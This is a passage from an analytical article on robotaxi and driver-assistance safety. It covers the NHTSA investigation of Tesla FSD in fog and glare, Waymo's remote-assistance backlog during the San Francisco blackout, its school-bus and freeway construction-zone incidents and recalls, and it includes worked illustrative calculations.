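Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times (Daily Journal, *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*). This is a serious argument, because drivers can see fog and feel the sun in their eyes, and they don't need an on-screen message to tell them to slow down. But they can't directly judge how well the cameras are working. A driver whose car has handled haze well for months may reasonably assume that it can detect the vehicle ahead.

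Tesla's publicity has encouraged that assumption. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether they are accurate. They include a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and one by the company that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". In an earlier message, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, pointed out that Tesla's own manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, and was concerned about public statements that updates would reduce the need for attention.

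In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this version handles speed better in bad weather but monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving profiles. If the visibility warning is unreliable, safety depends more on the driver's attention, so looser monitoring makes a missed warning more dangerous.

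Musk has also defended the decision to drop radar. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he said Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar only lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more confusion than information. He added that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with their eyes. Conflicting sensors do create difficulties, because the software must decide which to trust. But even if radar is a nuisance on a clear day, it could still be valuable in fog, where, as Jalopnik points out, it works much better than a camera.

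NHTSA has asked Tesla for the emails, test records and reports behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already submitted. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. The document is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what it contains.

Tesla's main technical method for handling glare is "direct photon-counting". NHTSA reports in its summary of the preliminary evaluation that Tesla described this in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses raw light readings from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail in very bright areas. It is less clear how much this would help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

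The agency has asked for test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It also asked whether Tesla changed the cut-offs for its visibility warnings because of the feature. If the cameras do work better in glare, fewer warnings would be appropriate. If Tesla has overestimated the improvement, raising the cut-off would cause more missed warnings.

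### The unpublished reply

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond fully. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include requests for each alert's confidence value and the effects of reducing false braking. The August deadline still applied to the cut-offs and error counts for the two failsafe programs, the time intervals, and the change in the alert's colour and sound.

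By early December 2026, there was no public version of Tesla's reply and no sign of a recall or a final finding. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an overview of the federal investigations into Tesla written after an October crash, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in this investigation.

The answers may never become public. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, arguing that releasing them would help competitors improve their technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of a later response, so no public version of it exists.

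Tesla took the same approach with its robotaxis, which will have no driver to rely on once nobody sits at the wheel. In May 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla how the robotaxis would cope with poor visibility, according to Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025). Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025) reported that Tesla wanted all its answers withheld from the public.

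Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, since training data and software designs are valuable to competitors, but there is less reason to keep error counts secret. Competitors would learn little about how to build a visibility monitor from a table like the one above, but outside researchers could use it to check how many dangerous situations the warning misses.

### Why fog should be easier than a closed road

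A numerical monitor should work well for poor visibility, because glare saturates part of the picture and fog lowers its contrast, and software can measure both. Engineers can also test the monitor under known conditions, for example by filling a test area with fog of a set density and recording the distance at which the system stops detecting a parked car. NHTSA has asked Tesla for such detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

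Poor visibility is still hard to measure. A small patch of glare may be harmless in the sky but dangerous if it covers the only vehicle ahead, so an average over the whole image can mislead. If NHTSA confirms its concerns, this will be a case where the trigger missed a hazard that its developers had anticipated and built a dedicated monitor to detect. A better monitor or an additional sensor could plausibly fix much of that problem.

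Neither would enable the car to interpret a scene. Digital Trends describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. If the cameras had a clear view of the cones and flares, even a perfect visibility monitor would not have warned him.

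## Waymo's requests for remote help

Waymo's robotaxis requested help from a person in both cases below. Many of the answers came late in San Francisco in December 2025, and a person gave the wrong answer in Austin about three weeks later.

### How a request works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, replied in a ten-page letter.

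Waymo's remote assistants work from a shared pool rather than each watching particular cars. Each request from a car goes to an assistant certified for that type of question. Some requests are only about whether the cabin is clean or occupied, while others are for a path around an obstacle. Assistants take seconds, on average, to answer. The software keeps control of the car while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant replies.

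The software also decides whether to use the advice. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Assistants can't steer, except that a specially trained team in the United States can prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move off the road at about 3 km/h. Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

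About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The fleet has more than 3,000 cars and drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour of an assistant's shift. A team this small can keep up only if the cars seldom need to wait for an answer.

Waymo has not published what triggers a request. McNamara writes that a car requests help in an "ambiguous situation" where more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed. A request therefore does not necessarily indicate a low confidence score, and Waymo may use fixed rules, scores or something else. May Mobility told the same senator that its assistants can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, which sounds like a rule-based trigger.

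Waymo also keeps the number of requests secret. McNamara argues that the figure would help competitors and reveal little about the cars' performance, since they resolve most requests alone. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies had refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are. McNamara has a point that the raw total would exaggerate the cars' dependence on people. But Waymo could publish the figure that mattered in San Francisco, which is how often a car has to stand still until somebody answers.

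### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes they first requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go.

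Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars detected the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The cars are designed to wait for an answer before they cross, so some stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

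Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the Commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. Some cars must have stopped more than once, so the total is not the number of cars that stalled, although SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had. Waymo adds that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams and so overstates the delays caused by unanswered requests.

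The delays still did harm, and Waymo's hotline for emergency services was failing at the same time as the cars' own requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported from a March 2026 city hearing that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

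### Why one cause can swamp the staff

A hypothetical example can show how a team with plenty of spare capacity falls so far behind. Suppose 800 cars share ten assistants, and a car always stands still until it gets its answer. Each answer takes 30 seconds on average, so the team can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening, each car needs an answer once every 80 minutes, which makes 10 requests a minute. In a power cut, each car also asks about a dark traffic signal every 20 minutes, which adds 40 requests a minute.

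| Invented example | Normal evening | Power cut | Power cut, with 90% fewer questions about dark signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute at the start | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Answers possible per minute | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average time from request to answer | 30 seconds | 24 minutes, once the queue settles | 32 seconds |
| Cars standing still for an answer | 5 | 480 | 8 |

On the normal evening, the requests have unrelated causes. One car is blocked by a double-parked van, another by a closed gate. More than 20 requests arrive in the same minute only about once every ten hours, and the team soon catches up. After months of such figures, a manager could reasonably conclude that the team was twice as large as it needed to be.

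The power cut gives every car the same reason to ask. At first the backlog grows by 50 − 20 = 30 requests a minute. The growth slows because a waiting car sends no new requests, and it stops when the cars still moving ask only as many questions as the team can answer:

moving cars × (50 / 800) = 20

moving cars = 320

The other 480 cars are standing still. At 20 answers a minute, each waits 480 / 20 = 24 minutes. Waymo would need at least 25 assistants in this example to keep pace, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal evening.

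The real queue was probably more complicated. Waymo's cars can resolve requests themselves, which shortens the queue, but stationary cars can also block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis trapped behind other robotaxis in pictures of the jams. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may help a car that still can't move because the one in front is waiting for help. Smith suggests that a company may have to manage its cars as one system and unblock some of them first.

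A car could also stop waiting after a set time. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes such a requirement for Aurora's driverless trucks, which must remain safe if an assistant fails to answer for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. McNamara describes a similar fallback at Waymo for a lost connection. During the power cut, however, the problem was a shortage of available assistants, and Waymo has not said how long a car will wait if the connection works but nobody replies. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

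Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The timeline partly supports him, since Waymo had five hours between the first dark signals and the surge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup staff for such emergencies, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But the trigger's design also contributed, because the cars had a rule for dark signals and were requesting confirmation to apply it. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and had to adapt them to a larger fleet.

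### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo made two main changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

Waymo has not explained how the software uses that information, but probability shows why it could help. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software also mistakes one lit signal in 10,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of low sun. A signal that looks dark is then dark only about half the time, so it makes sense for the car to ask for remote help. In a blackout where nine in ten signals are dark, the same camera reading is right more than 99.99% of the time. A confidence score calibrated on ordinary driving would miss this difference, because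 calibration only makes the score accurate on average across that driving.

The last column of the table shows the results if this knowledge removes nine in ten of the questions about dark signals. The same ten assistants can then handle the remaining requests, with an average delay only two seconds longer than normal. This is much cheaper than keeping 25 people on duty in case the power fails.

The remedy depends on Waymo having foreseen why many cars would request help at once. An earthquake or a flood could also cause hundreds of simultaneous requests, and a map of the power cut would not help resolve them. Even in a blackout, the map shows only why a traffic light is off. Police directed traffic at some of San Francisco's junctions where the lights were out, and a car that crosses more decisively still has to detect the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over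 closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over its response to people directing traffic.

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. SFCTA reports that the company would not tell the city how many assistants it had for each car, how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without that information, outsiders can't work out whether the next surge would overwhelm the staff again.

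### School buses and the first fix

Waymo was already under scrutiny over school buses before the power cut. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

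Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a rule to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

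Waymo does not describe any request for help in these cases. The software acted without help and misinterpreted the scene. Other vehicles should stay where they are when a bus has its stop arm out, but they may need to move when a bus is trying to pull away. Waymo's fix prioritized staying put for the bus over keeping out of the way.

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the incident of 12 January happened after the installation was complete.

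### A yes-or-no question in Austin

According to the NTSB, a school bus was loading children at about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, when an empty Waymo car approached on the other side of an undivided road. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus, which still had its lights flashing and stop arms out.

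Whatever triggered the request, it came in time, while the car was safely stopped. Part of the problem was that the request combined two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the assistant could not see any signals. With separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arms, the software could have compared each answer with its own camera data. The NTSB has not said whether the assistant could choose "unsure".

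The assistant may also have seen an image in which the bus's lights looked off. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, and a still image or short clip can catch them between flashes. The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw, but Waymo and the school district planned to test the buses' lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Despite that headline, the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

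Even a correct "No" can become outdated within seconds, because a bus may have pulled up without yet extending its stop arm. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) includes passing a bus that is preparing to load in the behaviour under investigation. The question also did not cover children. An assistant asked whether anyone was boarding, waiting or about to cross would have had to look at the whole street before the car moved.

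A person or program that relied on the surrounding traffic would have concluded that the bus was not loading. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Four had passed before the assistant answered.

A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children rather than keep an empty car waiting a little longer. Waymo could therefore accept a "Yes" from one assistant but require two for a "No". If each assistant wrongly says "No" in one case out of 100, two independent assistants would both do so in one case out of 10,000. But their errors would not be independent if both saw the same poor video, so the second assistant would need a longer clip or a view from another camera.

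A second opinion would take more staff time, and questions about school buses are likely to cluster in the hours before and after school. Waymo measures its assistants on both speed and accuracy. Measuring speed makes sense for clearing a queue, but a question about a school bus may deserve more time.

### Could the car have refused the answer?

Waymo defends remote assistance mainly by saying that the car can reject bad advice. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, makes the same case and compares the assistants to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. Markey's office replies that in Austin the car followed a wrong answer and broke the law.

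The Austin case shows a limit to Waymo's claim, though it doesn't disprove it in general. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and wait if a cyclist is in the way, but it is less able to check the answer to a question its software could not settle. The car could still have asked again at any sign of a flashing light or an extended arm. Waymo has not said whether the software had detected either when it accepted the "No".

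Markey's office also asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence had contributed. Its wider concern is that half of Waymo's assistants hold licences from the Philippines, where the rules of the road differ. That concern is reasonable but doesn't fit this case well, because the assistant worked in Michigan. McNamara puts the median one-way delay to Waymo's American centres at about 150 milliseconds. A delay that short can't explain the assistant's answer, because the bus still had its arms out when the car passed.

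### The federal investigations

Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026, Austin's schools had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing their buses, and Atlanta's had recorded nine. In one of the earlier Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

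CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were on the road, and that Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars dealt safely with thousands of school buses a week, had not hit anyone in the incidents of improper passing, and performed better around buses than human drivers. He also pointed out that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school bus passing violations a year.

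Koopman reached the opposite conclusion in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also argues that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

Neither side has published enough data to settle the comparison. Human drivers commit far more violations, but there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. The useful figure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many of these encounters each car had had. Without a good answer from Waymo, a pause during school hours was a modest request, since the danger is limited to predictable times. The pause would have done some harm if passengers had switched to more dangerous human-driven cars, but Waymo could have estimated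 that too.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA has since closed that investigation in favour of the query and has withheld the total number of incidents from the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

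The majority shows that the update did not end the problem, but not that the rate stayed the same. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the later incidents could have come from a much longer period. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging because the period includes parts of two school years. But a citation requires someone to record the violation, and Koopman notes that most of the known cases came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas the Atlanta reports depended on witnesses.

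NHTSA now has to find out what caused the later incidents. The January case suggests there may be several causes, since changing how the software responds to a bus would not correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant. In its December 2025 letter, the agency had already asked how Waymo designs the screen its assistants use, and what criteria the car or an assistant uses to decide that the car may pass a stopped bus. Waymo's replies are not public.

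The NTSB opened a separate investigation in January 2026, and it was also still under way in early December. CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but it could publish what the assistant in Novi saw before answering "No".

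## Waymo in freeway construction zones

In San Francisco and Austin, Waymo's cars at least stopped and requested help, but on freeways in 2026 they repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo has not said whether any of those cars contacted a remote assistant for help.

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Drivers on these freeways regularly pass roadworks where people are on foot a few metres from fast traffic, separated from it only by cones and signs.

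### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

Waymo described the first cases in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on the cars' maps. An internal safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

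On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed them off. Elliot Slade, a passenger on US 101, told ABC7 Los Angeles that the car went through the cones and immediately sped up (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Slade also told CBS News of construction signs, lights and police in the distance. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. It was probably one of the seven, because Slade's post about the ride, reproduced in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), is dated 19 May.

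Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it on 17 June. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that had its fifth-generation software and could drive on freeways without a driver.

Waymo reported in an amended filing of 2 July that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June. But *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) and *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* date the return, which started in Phoenix, to 29 July, when Waymo said it was "welcoming riders on freeways again". The cars may therefore have driven on freeways for about five weeks without public passengers, though Waymo has not explained the gap.

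### Two faults with the same result

According to Waymo's description of the defect, the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone "and/or" enter one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo does not say which fault applied to which of the seven cars.

A simple model shows how different these faults are. Suppose a car is behind a hazard, such as a truck shedding its load, and the lane beside it is coned off. Let q be the probability the software gives to that lane being closed, C the cost its developers have assigned to entering a closed lane, and h the cost of staying behind the hazard. The car moves over when

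q × C < h

With h set at 20, the invented figures below give three outcomes.

| Software's view of the coned-off lane | q | C | q × C | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise the closure | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | Enters |
| Recognises the closure but gives it too little weight | 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 | Enters |
| Recognises the closure and gives it enough weight | 0.99 | 1,000 | 990 | Stays out |

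In the first two rows, the car makes the same mistake with nearly the same expected loss, and a passenger or a police officer could not tell the two cases apart. Better cameras would not help with the error in the second row. A confidence threshold could not catch it either, because the software assigns a 99% probability to the lane being closed.

The second fault is misinterpreting the cones, which can happen even if the software has detected every one. Cones are light and do little damage, and the gaps between them may be wide enough for a car, so a planner that treats them only as obstacles can steer between them. But cones matter mainly because they warn drivers that workers or machinery may be in the lane beyond.

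Raising the weight C would have helped in these cases, but no fixed value is right everywhere, because the right weight depends on who is behind the cones and who is directing traffic. A police officer may direct traffic into a coned-off lane to get it past a crash. If a truck is sliding across the open lane and the closed one is empty, crossing the cones may be the safest choice. Waymo's school bus fault of 2025 came from a similar conflict between two priorities.

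Waymo's real planner might not use explicit costs. The company has not identified the "other freeway hazards", and it left the field for the defect's cause blank in both the June filing and the amended version.

The cars' internal logs, which outsiders don't have, could settle much of this. If the software gave a closure a low probability, Waymo needs better recognition, whereas a high probability would mean the fault lay in the planner's priorities. If the probability rose and fell several times as the car approached, a trigger based on instability might have caught the problem. The logs would also show whether the car requested help, how long it waited, and what answer it received.

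### Slowing down on suspicion

In its June filing, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without giving details. It began installing the update on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. According to the amended filing, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car "may be in a construction zone", and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to allow more remote assistance once a car is inside one.

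The rule about slowing down lets the car act before the evidence is conclusive. Chow's rule implies that a response needs less evidence when taking it unnecessarily causes a smaller loss. The losses below are invented.

| Response | Loss if the car is in roadworks | Loss if the freeway is open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 200 | 8 |
| Stop in the lane | 100 | 400 |

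If p is the probability that the car is in roadworks, slowing down has a lower expected loss than keeping its speed when

200p + 8(1 − p) < 1,000p

which is true for any p above about 1%. Stopping becomes the best choice only above about 80%. A system with a single cut-off for handing over or stopping would do nothing in the wide range between, where slowing down is most useful. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 85 metres to stop from 105 km/h but only 19 metres from 50 km/h, not counting the delay before the brakes act.

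However, slowing to 50 km/h on an open freeway where other cars are doing 105 could cause a rear-end crash, so the loss of 8 might be far too low in heavy traffic at night. Waymo has not published its cut-off or how often the rule slows cars needlessly.

The rule also will not slow the car when the software puts the probability of a construction zone at, say, 0.1%, which is likely if it has not recognised the signs at all. As Waymo words it, the rule applies when the car may already be in the zone, so it makes an entry less dangerous but does not prevent one.

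Slowing down is also not always enough, as Waymo had found with floods. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its software because, by its own description, a car on faster roads "may slow but not stop" after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

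### Closed lanes again in the autumn

Waymo expanded its freeway service to Austin in September. Citing the new recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. Waymo said none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

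Three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates this to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* dates it to the following week, which would fit the three incidents of 9 November, but it also places a police traffic break of 6 November in that week, so its dating may be imprecise. Both dates could be right if three cars entered closures on each day.

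On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones. It noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrective action for the 18 May incidents.

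When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also paused freeway service in its other markets (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Two days later it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. Rivers puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles running fifth- or sixth-generation software, apparently the whole fleet.

The June remedy did not solve the problem, but the counts don't show whether it reduced the rate of events. Waymo reported 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and was running a larger service by the autumn so, as with school buses, a fair comparison would need the number of encounters in each period.

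For now, the remedy is to keep driverless cars off freeways altogether. This is a simple rule-based trigger, a boundary on a map, and it does not require the car to interpret cones. However, it makes some trips longer and more expensive. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV's statement does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum number of entries into closed areas per thousand closures.

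### When police override the usual rules

The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 on 6 November. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, slowing or holding all traffic behind their patrol cars so that someone could work on the road ahead. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car usually does this by switching on its lights and zigzagging slowly across every lane.

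A driverless Waymo tried to get past patrol cars on a freeway, and officers used their vehicles to block it. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the officers wanted to clear debris. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a construction vehicle ahead, with workers standing on the freeway. Despite Jalopnik's headline, the car did not get through. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes it edging towards an opening and hesitating before returning to the queue. The hesitation might mean the software was uncertain, or only that the gap was closing.

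Judged as ordinary traffic, the scene was a good opportunity to overtake, because the vehicles ahead were slow or stopped and there was an opening beside them. An empty lane does not trigger a time-to-collision rule, and a high confidence score for "police car" does not make the planner stay behind. The officers had made it wrong to pass, but they had not put up a sign or changed a marking.

Now that developers know about traffic breaks, they can write a rule for them. The software has to treat a patrol car's weaving as an instruction to everyone behind it. The rule must not be so broad that it also covers a patrol car parked on the shoulder with its lights flashing, which drivers are usually expected to pass. Traffic breaks can confuse people too. Hogan admits being confused by a first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. If the software can't interpret a patrol car's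 swerving, the car could also slow down and stay behind it while requesting help.

California also lets local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles must not enter and must leave if already inside, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Cars receive the boundary electronically, so they do not have to work out what officers mean. This works better for a fire or a long closure than for a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over before anyone could send out the boundary.

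At intersections where an officer directs traffic, an instruction can remain in force after the officer disappears from view. Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November over such a case. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filing's account of a crash on 8 May. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

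The car had therefore recognized the hand signal, but it apparently did not retain the signal once the officer was out of view. A person at the same intersection would assume that "stop" still applied until the officer waved them on. Uber's software in Tempe also discarded history that it needed.

One possible rule is for the car to wait whenever it loses sight of the person directing traffic, and to request remote help if they don't reappear within several seconds. But after a football match or in a power cut, many cars could lose sight of officers at once and overload the remote assistants. Waymo took from mid-September to 6 November to install its own update, and has not explained how long a car now treats a hidden officer's signal as binding. Hogan raises other cases that remembering an officer's signal would not solve. The person waving may not be an officer, or the diversion may lead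 onto a freeway where the robotaxi is not allowed to drive.

### What the crash record counts

Waymo's overall crash record is good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than human drivers', according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The institute cautioned that differences in reporting rules make the two rates hard to compare. Potter cites Waymo's own figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled last year as the fleet grew, but an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

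These figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo has an interest in its own figures, but they all favor Waymo. They are a strong reason not to judge robotaxis by a few alarming videos. The freeway restriction, like a pause around school buses, could cause some crashes if passengers switch to human-driven cars.

Crash counts leave out cars that drive through construction zones without hitting anything. At the time of the June recall, federal data listed four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near freeways around Phoenix, none of them in a construction zone, but Waymo's filing describes six entries into construction zones there in April alone.

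The lack of collisions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of 11 entries in a row without one:

(1 − 0.24)^11 ≈ 0.05

The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can brake for workers and vehicles they detect. But eleven entries are too few to establish that the risk is lower, especially as several cars may have entered the same closure.

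Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Its cars make more than half a million trips a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is roughly one for every 260,000 trips. That rate is a poor measure of the risk to road crews, because most of those trips may never have come near a closed freeway lane. A better measure would be how often Waymo cars that reach a crew's cones drive through them, but Waymo has not published that number. Driving into a closed lane also does not count as a disengagement when nobody is at the wheel to take over.

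## Disengagement records from California and Munich

For more than a decade, California collected records from companies of when test drivers took over from automated cars. These records cover millions of miles but contain little technical detail. Researchers in Munich tested a car over only 236 kilometres, but they kept its logs and could check what the software had detected before each takeover.

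### What companies had to report

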